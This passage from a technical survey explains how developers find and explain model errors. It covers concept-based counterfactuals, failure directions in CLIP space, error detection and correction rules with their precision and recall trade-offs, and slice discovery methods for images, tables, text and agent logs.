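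### Skin photographs and X-rays

CCE's two medical tests used models whose flaws had not been introduced on purpose. The first model classified skin photographs into 114 conditions. Its training data for allergic contact dermatitis had 259 images of the lightest skin tones, 137 of intermediate tones and 24 of dark tones. The model misclassified 24 images of this condition on dark skin, and for 23 of them CCE ranked "dark skin type" among the three concepts most worth removing.

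That fits the shortage of training images, but it doesn't show how large the problem is. The model's overall accuracy was only 20%, so it was also wrong about most light-skinned patients, and we would need the error rate for each skin tone to compare them. The count of 24 errors is also puzzling. A random fifth of the images went to the test set, which should include about six dark-skinned cases of this condition, so some of the 24 may have come from the training data. CCE also suggested irrelevant concepts such as "water" and "ashcan" for some skin images, perhaps because they resemble a relevant texture missing from the bank. Abid and colleagues expect users to discard these, which a dermatologist can do more safely than a developer.

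The other model was trained to detect collapsed lungs on frontal X-rays from one American hospital. Abid and colleagues tested it on images from another hospital, which included some side views. They chose 150 side views that the model got wrong, and "lateral view" had the largest negative score in all 150. This explanation is almost certainly right, because the training data contained no side views. But the researchers already knew the cause, selected the images by it, and had added "lateral view" to the bank. The result shows that CCE can reliably confirm a suspicion, but a developer who had not thought of the camera angle would not have had the concept in the bank.

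### From one mistake to a set of them

CCE also has a batch mode, which learns one shared list of weights for a set of mistakes. It replaces the loss in the formula with the average loss over the set, so it favours weights that move most images towards their true labels. The result is a group-wise counterfactual explanation of the mistakes. In the tests with planted flaws, the batch mode ranked the planted concept as one of the main causes.

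The batch mode also averages the limits on each weight, so it may add a concept to images that already contain it. For example, if half the images could take a weight of 1.25 for water and the other half already contain water, the shared limit of about 0.63 lets the method add water to both halves. If the mistakes have two unrelated causes, the shared change may be a compromise that describes neither. It makes sense to group mistakes by true and predicted class before running the batch mode, and to check how many of them the shared change corrects.

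In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) collect all the images that share one misclassification, such as satellite images of lakes that the model classifies as pasture. For each image, they look for the smallest sets of concepts whose erasure from the features changes the prediction. They then count how often each set recurs, rather than averaging. Ten or fewer sets were enough to account for every image in most of the cases they studied, and sets of one or two concepts applied to more images than larger sets did.

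Some of that coverage arises because an image could have hundreds or even thousands of valid explanations. But when the researchers mixed images from different kinds of behaviour, each explanation applied to a much smaller share of them, so the common explanations did describe something particular to a kind of behaviour. Those explanations were not always sensible. For pictures of lakes that one model took for forest, two of the five most widely shared were "smoke, rat and duck" and "fog, rat and duck". The method also requires only that erasing a set of concepts change the prediction, so a developer still has to check whether the new class is the true one.

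Both methods impose concepts on a model that was trained without them. A concept bottleneck model is instead built to predict a list of concepts from the image and then compute the class from that list alone. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) corrects an error in such a model by replacing predicted concepts with their true values, starting with the one that helps most, until the model predicts the right class. If one replacement is enough, the developer knows which concept the model predicted wrongly, because the predicted class depends on it. The method requires true labels for the concepts as well as the class.

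When no bank exists, an image can replace the list. *CoLa-DCE* (Motzkus, Hellert and Schmid, 2024) generates a counterfactual image but allows only a few of the classifier's internal channels to guide the change, and shows example images of what each channel responds to. This restriction lets the user see which features changed and where, but fewer of the new images receive the intended class. With 20 channels, 82% to 85% did, compared with 92% to 96% for the same generator without the restriction.

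All these searches aim at the true label or start from a known error. Pohland and Tomlin (2025), in *Explaining Low Perception Model Competency with High-Competency Counterfactuals*, need neither. They change an image until the model's competency score is high. This score estimates the chance that the prediction is right, based on the classifier's confidence and the image's resemblance to the training data. They tested their methods on images they had degraded in known ways, such as by darkening them or adding noise. The most reliable method raised the score far enough for 98% of the pictures of lunar terrain and 100% of those of German speed-limit signs. Comparing the original image with the changed one can show, for example, that darkness lowered the score. This approach cannot reveal mistakes that the model makes with a high score, and a model that has learned a spurious correlation may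 make many of them.

### A direction that separates errors from successes

CCE asks what would correct a mistake. A different approach asks what the mistakes have that the successes lack. Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, do this for one true class at a time:

1. Run the model on labelled images that it did not see in training.
2. Take all the images of one class, say cats, and mark each prediction as right or wrong.
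3. Convert the images into lists of numbers with CLIP, a separate model that places pictures and sentences in the same space, so that a photograph of a cat lies near the words "a photo of a cat".
4. Fit a linear SVM that separates the wrong predictions from the right ones.
5. Store the direction at right angles to its boundary. Images far along it are the ones on which the model is most likely to fail.

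The separate space matters because, within one true class, a prediction is wrong exactly when the model chooses another class. An SVM given only the information the model uses would therefore tend to rediscover the model's own boundary. Among the lender's applicants who would repay, the wrongful refusals are those who score less than 8, so an SVM fitted to income and credit history would reproduce the lender's own rule. To find something new, it would need other information about the applicants, such as when they arrived in the country. Jain and colleagues give a related reason for using CLIP. A model can memorise rare training images, and its own features for those images then differ from its features for similar new ones.

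CLIP also turns sentences into numbers, so it can help name the direction. The developer supplies a plain caption, such as "a photo of a cat", and a list of more specific ones. The method subtracts the plain caption's numbers from each specific caption's and picks the caption whose difference points furthest along the failure direction. For one model, the hard cats were white cats on grass. The method can only choose from the developer's list, so it has the same weakness as a concept bank.

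The researchers tested the method on a model that classifies faces as old or young, trained on data where most old faces were men and most young faces were women. Old women and young men made up 33% of the images but 89% of those the SVM flagged as errors. In another test, the researchers made one subtype scarce in each of 20 groups of objects and animals, such as beavers among aquatic mammals. The caption for the scarce subtype ranked first in 80% of the groups and first or second in 95%.

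A test on chest X-rays is closer to ordinary use, because nobody had planted a flaw. The model's task was to detect fluid around the lungs, and the direction for healthy patients pointed to blurred, dark images. Many of these were AP views, where the beam enters from the front. Hospitals often use them for patients too ill to stand.

| Images of patients without fluid | Share |
|---|---|
| AP views among all images | 38% |
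| AP views among the model's errors | 55% |
| AP views among the images the SVM flagged | 60% |

The model was wrong on 12.6% of these images overall. Combined with the shares in the table, this gives an error rate of about 18% on the AP views, roughly double the 9% on the others. Jain and colleagues suggest that the model may use the view as a sign of illness. The errors could also arise because AP images are less clear, or because sicker patients may have other conditions that cause errors. The direction doesn't show which explanation is right. It is also a poor detector of individual errors. The SVM flagged 28% of the images, so even if it caught every mistake, the model would have been right on more than half of the flagged images.

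On everyday photographs, Jain and colleagues also tested whether the direction affects the model or only accompanies its errors. They used an image generator to shift a typical picture of each class along the direction or away from it. The model did worse on the "hard" pictures and better on the "easy" ones. They then generated 100 pictures per class from the hard captions and retrained the last layer on them. This raised accuracy on real images matching those captions more than training on generic synthetic pictures did. The gain is stronger evidence than the SVM alone because it shows that adding examples of the kind the captions describe helps correct the errors.

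A single direction per class can clearly capture at most one kind of failure. If the model fails on white cats on grass and also on cats in the dark, the direction has to fall somewhere between the two. Jain and colleagues name this as a limitation, and clustering methods such as Domino look for several groups instead. In *PRIME*, Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2024) criticize both kinds of method, which look for hard directions or clusters and describe them afterwards. They find that the descriptions are often poor and that the images in a group often don't belong together.

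Similar directions exist inside language models, with a similar risk. A developer can train a linear classifier, usually called a probe, on a model's internal state to tell right answers from wrong ones. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) reports that such a probe picked the correct answer to 68.6% of questions in a school science test, compared with 62.2% for a method that uses only how the state changes from layer to layer. On reasoning tests that neither had been trained on, the probe's lead shrank to 0.9 percentage points. The probe's input contained more of the answers' wording, and wording that goes with errors in one test may not in another.

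Some predictors of failure don't produce a direction. *Medical AI Encodes a "Feeling of Error"* (2026) trains a classifier to predict failures from the internal concepts of a model that outlines tumours, then ranks the concepts by how much they contribute. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) predicts which kind of failure a robot is about to have, so that the robot can stop, retry or call a person. The signs of failure learned from one set of tasks carried over poorly to others. On a real robot doing familiar tasks, the probe's top prediction was 171% more accurate than always naming the most common failure, but on new tasks it was only 8% more accurate.

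### Rules that detect and correct errors

It is also possible to leave the input and the model as they are and change only the output. Shakarian, Simari and Bastian (2025), in *Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI*, review a family of methods called error detection and correction rules, which come in two forms:

*x* is an error if the model predicts α and condition 1 or condition 2 or … holds for *x*

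*x* belongs to class β if the model predicts α and a certain condition holds for *x*

In one example, a model labels a picture of a car both "Toyota" and "US". A detection rule marks the label "Toyota" as wrong whenever "US" accompanies it, and a correction rule changes it to "Dodge". People list the possible conditions for these rules, and an algorithm uses labelled data to choose among them. The conditions can come from knowledge of the subject, the model's other labels or a second model.

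Such rules can work only if mistakes repeat. *The Value of Being Wrong* (2026) finds that when the classes are fixed, models often confuse the same true class with the same wrong class on new images. But when models answered open questions about pictures in their own words, only 3.0% of the wrong answers exactly repeated an earlier pair of right and wrong answers. These rules therefore suit classifiers better than models that give free-form answers.

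The model refuses 40 of the lender's 100 applicants, and 30 of those 40 would default. Suppose 12 of the refused applicants have no local credit history, and eight of the 12 would repay. A detection rule could withdraw the refusal of every applicant with no local history and leave those cases undecided.

| Refusals | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 40 | 28 |
| Correct | 30 | 26 |
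| Precision (share of refusals that are correct) | 75% | 93% |
| Recall (share of the 36 defaulters refused) | 83% | 72% |

Shakarian and colleagues prove how far each figure moves. Let *P* be the precision and *R* the recall before the rule. The rule's support *s* is the share of refusals for which the condition holds (12 of 40, or 0.3), and its confidence *c* is the share of those that are wrong (8 of 12, or 0.67). Then

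rise in precision = *s* / (1 − *s*) × (*c* − (1 − *P*))

fall in recall = (1 − *c*) × *s* × *R* / *P*

For the lender, precision rises by 0.3/0.7 × (0.67 − 0.25) = 0.18 and recall falls by 0.33 × 0.3 × 0.83/0.75 = 0.11, matching the table. Precision rises exactly when *c* is greater than 1 − *P*, that is, when the model is wrong more often under the condition than overall. Recall cannot rise, because a detection rule only withdraws predictions.

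These results don't require the condition and the errors to be independent, and they hold exactly for the population used to measure *s*, *c*, *P* and *R*. Those values may differ for next year's applicants. If most newcomers without a local history began to default, the lender's rule would start to lower precision. Shakarian and colleagues expect conditions based on logical contradictions to be more reliable when the data change, because a car cannot be both a Toyota and an American make, wherever the picture comes from.

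*Rule-Based Error Detection and Correction to Operationalize Movement Trajectory Classification* (Xi, Scaria and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm for choosing the conditions. The user sets the largest acceptable fall in recall. The algorithm repeatedly adds the condition that most increases the total number of detected errors, as long as the fall stays within the limit. The lender's condition lowers recall by 11 percentage points, so the algorithm would reject it with a limit of 10 points and accept it with a limit of 15.

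### Why detection is easier than correction

The lender may want to go further and approve the 12 applicants. Eight of these approvals would be right and four wrong, so the total number of mistakes would fall from 16 to 12. But the precision of approvals would drop from 54 out of 60 (90%) to 62 out of 72 (86%). Shakarian and colleagues prove that precision always drops when the relabelled cases are right less often than the predictions already in the class they join.

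The lender's model has only two classes, so any application it wrongly refuses should have been approved. With more classes, knowing that a label is wrong isn't enough to identify the right one. A well-trained model also already predicts the class that is most likely given the information it uses. Even if that class is right only 40% of the time under some condition, the next most likely may be right only 30% of the time, so relabelling would lower accuracy. A correction rule therefore needs a condition that adds information the model doesn't have or doesn't use.

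Xi and colleagues' experiments show how large the gap can be. They trained three neural networks to tell from GPS records whether someone was walking, cycling, driving or travelling by bus or train. The conditions for flagging an error were a speed above the highest seen in training for the predicted class, and the predictions of extra classifiers that each recognise one mode of travel. The table measures error detection by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of errors found and has a maximum of 1.

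| Network | F1 for detecting errors | Accuracy without rules | Accuracy with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN | 0.875 | 0.747 | 0.760 |
| LRCN with attention | 0.969 | 0.751 | 0.763 |
| CNN | 0.984 | 0.755 | 0.755 |

The network with the best detection rules gained nothing from correction. For LRCN, the rules found 78% of the errors, or about 20 errors per 100 predictions, but accuracy rose by only 1.3 points, equal to about one in 15 of the errors found. The rules would be useful for sending doubtful journeys to a person, but much less useful for relabelling them automatically.

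Correction helped more when the rules had learned from data the networks hadn't seen. In a further test, the researchers removed walking and driving from the training data, so the networks got every walking or driving journey wrong. They then let the rules, but not the networks, learn from a fifth of the available examples of the two missing modes. Accuracy reached 0.65 for all three networks, an improvement of 17% to 18%.

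Later work uses the same kind of rules for other purposes. *Error Detection and Constraint Recovery in Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification without Prior Knowledge* (Kricheli, Vo and colleagues, 2024) turns learned rules into constraints for retraining, so that a model that kept combining "Toyota" with "US" learns that the two exclude each other. *Error Detection and Correction for Interpretable Mathematics in Large Language Models* (2025) checks equations written by a language model and, if a rule fires, sends the problem back with the broken condition and advice on how to fix it. *Consistency-based Abductive Reasoning over Perceptual Errors of Multiple Pre-trained Models* (2025) gives each of several image models its own detection rules and looks for a combination of their predictions that agrees with known facts about the scene. A newer version, *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion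 of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models* (2026), also decides which classes to trust each model on.

### Repairing an output and explaining an error

The three approaches learn different things from the same mistakes, and they need different information once the learning is over.

| Method | What it learns | What it needs for a new input | What links the finding to the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
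| CCE | A change to the model's features, in named concepts | The true label and the model's internals | The change makes the prediction correct |
| Failure direction | A direction in a separate space | The input | Errors lie further along it than successes |
| Correction rule | A change to the output | The prediction and the condition | Errors are more common when the condition holds |

CCE comes closest to an explanation, because it tests the effect of intervening in the model's calculation. But it can't correct mistakes when the model is in use, because finding a correction requires the true label, and anyone who has that label doesn't need the classifier. A correction rule explains less, but it works on inputs without labels, and nobody has to understand why it works.

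Xi and colleagues' two kinds of condition illustrate the difference. If a rule rejects the label "bus" because the vehicle was moving faster than any bus in the training data, a developer learns that the network sometimes fails to account for speed. But if the rule rejects the label because a second classifier didn't classify the vehicle as a bus, the developer learns only that the two classifiers gave different results. The second kind of rule could detect more errors without showing why they happened.

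Even a condition that is easy to read may not be the cause of the model's mistakes. The lender's rule singles out applicants with no local credit history, and it would repair eight of the ten wrongful refusals. The loan formula counts an absent history as zero years, which is a plausible cause. But the 12 applicants it singles out may also have recently started new jobs or moved house, and a rule based on either fact might repair the same eight refusals. The lender could use any of the three rules right away, but to change the formula itself, it would have to find out which fact causes the mistakes.

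## How to find the groups of inputs on which a model fails

The lender's rule for applicants with no local credit history worked only because people had first listed the conditions to try. A developer who doesn't know what the model's errors have in common needs a way to find the group. Slice discovery methods search labelled data for groups of inputs, called slices, on which the model often errs, and many also suggest a description of each slice. Unlike a failure direction, they can return several kinds of failure for the same class. Developers should run them on labelled inputs outside the model's training data.

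### Searching recorded attributes

In tabular data, a slice can be a combination of recorded values, such as "recent arrival with an income between 60,000 and 80,000". There are usually too many combinations to check by hand. Twenty attributes with five values each allow more than three quadrillion slices, because a slice can fix each attribute at one value or leave it open.

Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, describe Slice Finder, which tries the simplest descriptions first:

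1. Divide numerical attributes into ranges.
2. For each single condition, such as "no local history", compare the model's average loss (higher when the true label gets a low probability) on the inputs that meet it with its average loss on all the others.
3. Report the slice if the difference is both large enough and statistically significant.
4. Add a second condition to the slices that did not pass, and test again.
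5. Stop after finding the requested number of slices.

To judge whether a difference is large enough, Slice Finder uses the effect size, which takes account of how much the loss varies from one input to the next:

effect size = √2 × (average loss in the slice − average loss elsewhere) / √(variance in the slice + variance elsewhere)

By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Chung and colleagues give these figures for a model that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000:

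| Slice | People | Average loss | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 30,000 | 0.35 | |
| Men | 20,000 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Women | 10,000 | 0.22 | −0.29 |
| Master's degree | 1,600 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| Doctorate | 400 | 0.56 | 0.33 |

Far fewer women than men in this dataset earn over $50,000, so a model can have a low loss on women by nearly always predicting the lower income, even if it misses many of the women who earn more. The model's seemingly better performance on women could therefore hide this failure. Comparing men and women within each true income class would reveal it.

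Testing many slices also produces false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of flagging a harmless slice, eight independent tests have a 34% chance of flagging at least one, and 100 tests have a 99% chance. Slice Finder limits this with alpha-investing, which starts with a small budget of acceptable false alarms. Each test spends some of the budget, and each discovery adds to it. Slice Finder tests the largest slices first, when the budget is most likely to be intact.

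Slice Finder does not look inside a slice that it has already reported, so it can miss a smaller group where the model does much worse. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, instead give every slice a score and find the slices with the highest scores:

score = α × (*e*ₛ/*e* − 1) − (1 − α) × (*n*/*n*ₛ − 1)

Here *e*ₛ is the error rate in the slice, *e* is the overall error rate, and *n*ₛ and *n* are the numbers of inputs in the slice and in the whole dataset. The first part raises the score of slices with high error rates, and the second lowers the score of small slices.

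Suppose the lender's figures were ten times as large, so that 100 of 400 refusals are wrong. Of the 120 refused applicants with no local history, 80 would repay. Suppose also that 40 of those 120 earn at least 70,000, and that all 40 would repay.

| Slice | Refusals | Error rate | Score at α = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No local history | 120 | 67% | 1.47 |
| No local history, income of at least 70,000 | 40 | 100% | 2.40 |

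SliceLine would rank the smaller slice first, while Slice Finder would report the larger one and stop. No slice can score above zero at α = 0.5, the setting Sagadeeva and Boehm call balanced. A slice with half the inputs can have at most twice the overall error rate, and one with a tenth can have at most ten times, so the penalty for a slice's small size is always at least as large as the reward for its high error rate. A useful α has to be higher, and most of their experiments use 0.95.

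SliceLine can find the best slices without scoring every combination of conditions. Adding a condition can only remove inputs from a slice, so neither its size nor its number of errors can rise. This limits how high any narrower slice can score, and SliceLine skips those that cannot reach the current top few. On the census data, it searched combinations of up to three conditions in 5.6 seconds. On 192 million rows of advertising data, a cluster of computers searched combinations of up to six in less than 45 minutes.

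SliceLine does not correct for multiple testing. Sagadeeva and Boehm consider false discoveries unlikely because the slices have a minimum size and a person inspects the few that the search returns. But the search picks the highest scores out of thousands, and the highest scores tend to be partly due to luck. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026), which is about auditing language models, treats slice-finding tools as sources of candidates, provided the auditor keeps validation separate from the search.

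### Domino and groups of similar images

A photograph has no column for "taken at night" or "car interior". Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, dealt with this in three steps:

1. **Embed.** Convert each image into a list of numbers with a shared image-text model such as CLIP.
2. **Slice.** Group images that are close together in this space and have similar true labels and similar predictions.
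3. **Describe.** Average the images in each slice, subtract the average of its most common class, and choose the phrase closest to what remains from a list of thousands.

The second step uses a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of several groups. Each group has its own centre and spread in the embedding space and its own proportions of true labels and predictions. The method looks for the groups that make the observed data most probable, by maximising

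Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(*S*ⱼ) · P(*z*ᵢ | *S*ⱼ) · P(*y*ᵢ | *S*ⱼ)^γ · P(*ŷ*ᵢ | *S*ⱼ)^γ

where *z*ᵢ is the embedding of image *i*, *y*ᵢ its true label, *ŷ*ᵢ the model's prediction and *S*ⱼ a slice. If γ is 0, the labels and predictions have no influence, and the groups contain images that merely look alike. If γ is very large, all the cars that the model missed tend to end up together, whatever they look like. The user has to choose a value in between.

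In *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, Eyuboglu and colleagues try the method on a widely used image classifier, which made 155 mistakes when picking out the cars from 50,000 photographs. Domino's slices included car interiors, vintage trucks, racing cars and police vehicles. Another slice had no obvious theme, and several of the "mistakes" were mislabeled photographs of cars.

An example like this cannot show how many failing groups Domino missed, so Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases, each with a known failing group. In one example of this approach, they chose training photographs in which people with neckties usually wore glasses too. Among people without neckties, the resulting model was correct 99.1% of the time overall, but only about half the time for those wearing glasses.

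Domino found the known group in 36% of the 1,235 cases, while earlier methods found it in at most 23%. It also ranked the group's exact name, or a synonym, first in 35% to 41% of the tests on everyday photographs, depending on the type of failure. These were good results in 2022, but Domino still missed more than 60% of the groups. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such a tool could give developers a false sense of security.

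Using the tested classifier's own internal features instead of CLIP embeddings lowered precision by nearly 15 percentage points on everyday photographs. The gap was much smaller when the failure came from a spurious correlation, since a model that relies on glasses to detect neckties has to represent glasses internally. For these failures, just grouping the images by true and predicted class did better than Domino's mixture model. That may be enough when most of the false alarms for "necktie" are people with glasses.

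Most of these comparisons, and most later ones, use precision at 10, which is the share of a slice's ten best-fitting images that belong to the known group. Each known group is usually matched with the discovered slice that fits it best. A method can therefore score 100% while also returning many meaningless slices, and a developer who doesn't already know the groups has to work out which slices to trust.

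### CB-SLICE: wrong concepts or rare combinations

Domino's descriptions come from CLIP, so they may have little to do with how the tested model reached its predictions. CB-SLICE, by Konforti and colleagues, avoids this by working on concept bottleneck models, where the class depends only on the predicted concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake background". The method takes the misclassified inputs and proceeds as follows:

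1. **Find the concepts that matter.** For each concept, set its predicted value to "absent" and then to "present", and measure how much the class probabilities change. Keep the concepts with the largest effect.
2. **Group the errors.** Put together errors with similar predictions for these concepts, favouring groups that also share the same true concepts.
3. **Explain each group.** Change the concepts again to find out which ones do most to place an input in its group, and list those as keywords.

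The score in step 1 is

(1 − *c*) × *D*(class probabilities if absent, original) + *c* × *D*(class probabilities if present, original)

where *c* is the model's probability that the concept is present and *D* measures the difference between two sets of probabilities. If the model is 99% sure that a concept is present, the effect of removing it counts for only 1%. The score can therefore understate the importance of a concept that the model gets confidently wrong.

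Because a concept bottleneck model works in two stages, the keywords can show which stage failed. If the predicted concepts are wrong, the problem is in how the model reads the image. In one test, a model had to add two handwritten digits, each from 0 to 3. CB-SLICE found a group in which the model misread the right-hand 3 as a 2 and gave 5 instead of 6. Konforti and colleagues suggest adding more examples of 3s that look like 2s.

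If the model predicts the concepts correctly but the class wrongly, the error is in the second stage, often because the combination of concepts was rare in training. The researchers had coloured 90% of the pairs of 1s red, and the model often gave the wrong sum for the uncoloured ones. It recognised both digits correctly, but few training examples showed that pair without red. The remedy is more examples of the combination, since better digit recognition would not help.

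A slice of bird photographs shows how the concepts can correct a first guess about where a model fails. The model got about 80% of land birds photographed on water right, although its training data, which mostly showed land birds on land and water birds on water, would suggest that it fails on them. In the slice that CB-SLICE found, the model had also wrongly predicted "medium size". About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the dataset were water birds, including all those with a lake behind them.

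Konforti and colleagues compared CB-SLICE with five other methods on four datasets with known failing groups. The table shows the results for models whose two stages were trained one after the other. "Whole slice" is the share of the entire discovered slice, not just its top ten, that belongs to the known group.

| Dataset | Example of a known group | Top ten: CB-SLICE | Top ten: best rival | Whole slice: CB-SLICE | Whole slice: best rival |
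|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Land birds on water | 0.78 | 0.72 (Domino) | 0.70 | 0.25 (HiBug2) |
| CelebA | Blond men | 0.92 | 0.63 (Domino) | 0.66 | 0.51 (HiBug2) |
| MetaShift | Cats outdoors | 0.82 | 0.83 (GEORGE) | 0.76 | 0.69 (GEORGE) |
| MNIST-Sum | Uncoloured pairs of 1s | 0.95 | 0.50 (HiBug2) | 0.90 | 0.56 (HiBug2) |

GEORGE groups images of the same class by the classifier's internal features, and HiBug2 searches combinations of automatically generated tags. CB-SLICE's lead is clearest for whole slices, probably in part because it groups only errors, so correct predictions cannot dilute its slices.

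A CB-SLICE group contains only errors, and the method doesn't count the correctly classified inputs that fit the same description. A developer has to count them to find the group's error rate before calling it a systematic failure mode. The developer also needs a concept bottleneck model, with training labels for concepts that cover the failure. The bird dataset has 112 labelled concepts for parts of the bird and the background, but few datasets are labelled in such detail.

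### Medical images with reports and metadata

Liu and colleagues extended Domino to use other information that hospitals often have about an image, such as the radiologist's report and a record of how the image was taken. They convert the image, report and record into lists of numbers with a single medical model, join the lists and search for slices as Domino does. To describe a slice, they compare its misclassified cases with correctly classified ones of the same class and look for words that are more prominent in the reports and records of the misclassified cases.

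They tested this on a large collection of chest X-rays by building classifiers with known faults:

- **Spurious correlation:** a classifier for collapsed lungs whose healthy training images often showed medical devices.
- **Rare group:** a classifier for enlarged hearts that saw very few side views of the condition.
- **Wrong labels:** a classifier for any abnormal finding, with 30% of the labels reversed among frontal images that showed one.

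For each fault, they repeated the experiment 100 times with 1,000 training and 300 test images. These are the average precisions at 10:

| Information used | Spurious correlation | Rare group | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors, without slicing | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Image | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Image and record | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Record | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| Report and record | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
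| Image, report and record | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.51 |

The first row gives the share of all misclassified images that belong to the failing group, which is what a developer would see without slice discovery. Slicing helped a lot with the rare group, but the record given to the method already states whether an image is a side view, which is what defines that group. For wrong labels, only about half of the combinations beat the first row. More than half of the runs that used the record alone produced no valid slice, because the reversed labels also caused errors among healthy patients, and these errors outnumbered the group the method was supposed to find.

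Adding information did not always help. Combining all three sources worked worse than using the image alone for wrong labels and no better for the spurious correlation. The method weights every source equally, so an uninformative one can obscure the others.

Some descriptions also required medical knowledge. For the wrong labels, the most distinctive word was "portable". Portable machines take frontal images, so the word pointed to the right group, but a developer might have blamed the machines. Liu and colleagues also tried grouping only the misclassified images, as CB-SLICE does. Precision more than doubled for every type of information except the record alone, although they ran this test only once.

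### Testing guesses about object detection

An object detector has to find each object in a photograph, so one photograph can contain ten correct detections and one mistake. Methods that label the whole photograph "wrong" do not separate the mistake from the correct detections. Many mistakes also depend on relationships between objects, which simple tags express badly. For example, the tags "bicycle", "person" and "hidden" do not show whether the person is hiding the bicycle or the other way round.

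Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, start with guesses in ordinary language and then test them:

1. A language model lists situations that are likely to be difficult, such as "bicycle at night". It also reads captions of a sample of the images and suggests situations particular to that dataset.
2. For each object or mistake, a second model that can read images gives the probability that the guess describes it.
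3. The method keeps a guess if the error rate rises as this probability rises.

For example, it kept "dumpsters that visually resemble trucks". It rejected "very distant cars" because the error rate did not rise consistently. It had too few examples to judge cars largely hidden by trees.

Step 3 is less strict than it sounds, because chance could produce a steep slope. The method sorts the objects by probability, fits a line to one stretch of the list after another, each of which can be as short as five objects, and keeps the steepest slope. The researchers also tried requiring a rank correlation that is both strong and statistically significant, after correcting for the number of guesses tested. This worked about as well (F1 of 0.78 against 0.77) and is the safer choice.

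The whole method was tested on a benchmark built from more than 12,000 images. Three researchers studied the mistakes of several models and defined 21 kinds of failure for object detection and 21 for outlining objects. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours matching mistakes to these descriptions. On the detection part, GH-ESD had a precision at 10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2. It did better on missed objects (0.79) than on false detections (0.64). Guesses from the language model's general knowledge reached 0.62 on their own, and guesses from the captions only 0.21, so most of the useful guesses did not come from the data.

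GH-ESD also gave the developer much less to read. It returned 102 slices, 74% of which matched a known failure, while HiBug2 returned 3,666 combinations of tags, 36% of which did. However, the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro both to produce GH-ESD's guesses and to judge the matches. They also removed from the benchmark every mistake that did not fit one of their descriptions, whereas an ordinary detector makes many scattered errors that could produce false slices.

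The same paper reports perfect precision at 10 for Domino on the bird photographs, where Konforti and colleagues measured 0.53 for an ordinary classifier. The difference probably comes from the validation images. In the dataset's official validation set, bird and background aren't linked, so the failing groups are common and easy to find. Konforti and colleagues drew theirs from the training data, where these groups are rare. Most developers will have data more like theirs, so scores on balanced benchmarks are likely to be too optimistic.

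### Slices for language models

Errors in text can be hard to group automatically. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with GPT-5, which wrongly answered that Montreal is further north than London and that someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go south. The model may associate cold places with the north. A person can see that the two errors are alike, but they share few words.

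The method uses a person to label examples, but as few as possible. It starts with a few examples that someone has marked as belonging to a slice or not, and trains a small classifier on them to recognise the slice. The person then marks the example for which the classifier's prediction is least certain, and the process repeats.

The researchers tested this on a collection of online comments, using the internal features of Llama 3.1 8B. Some slices were easy to learn. A few hundred marked examples were enough for comments that mentioned women or Christians, probably because these often share words. Slices based on readers' reactions, such as "disagree" and "sad", were harder. These are the best results for "disagree":

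| Features | Classifier | Accuracy | Marked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw internal features | Neural network | 85.8% | 250 |
| Raw internal features | Support vector machine | 81.0% | 3,500 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Neural network | 82.2% | 1,460 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Support vector machine | 83.0% | 1,000 |

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's internal state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The best result needed labels for only 2% of about 12,500 available examples, though the neural network required careful tuning. Choosing uncertain examples to label worked better than choosing examples at random or for variety.

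These accuracies are hard to interpret without the size of the slice. If 80% of comments lay outside it, a classifier that always answered "no" would be 80% accurate. They also measure only how well the classifier recognised a slice that people had already defined, not the language model's error rate on that slice. The method is thus most useful to someone who has noticed a few similar errors and wants to find the rest.

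When language models act as agents, their logs provide another kind of evidence by recording each step they took. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) groups software-repair tasks by how the agent worked on them, for example by how much it moved back and forth between exploring the code, editing it and testing it. It uses an evolutionary search to look for slices of similar tasks on which the agent either mostly succeeds or mostly fails. After a change to the model or its instructions, developers can rerun a few tasks from each slice and use the logs to decide which slices to test first. This ranking was more effective than a random order at finding slices where performance had dropped. Because the slices are based on the agent's behaviour, a developer still has to find out what the tasks in a failing slice have in common.

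### How people interpret slices

Benchmarks with planted faults don't show whether people draw the right conclusions from slices. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 15 computer science students who knew some machine learning. The model detected everyday objects in photographs and had no planted faults.

Each student saw 12 slices of 20 photographs each and wrote down, for each slice, the kind of picture on which the model seemed to fail. Of the 60 slices, 20 came from Domino, 20 from a similar tool called PlaneSpot, and 20 were random selections of the model's errors. The researchers then looked for other photographs that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than on photographs of the object in general. They found enough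 photographs to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

| Source of the slice | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Domino helped (*p* < 0.001), but the difference between PlaneSpot and random errors was not statistically significant. Even with Domino, more than a quarter of the descriptions were wrong. Someone who acted on a wrong description might spend months collecting pictures that wouldn't improve the model.

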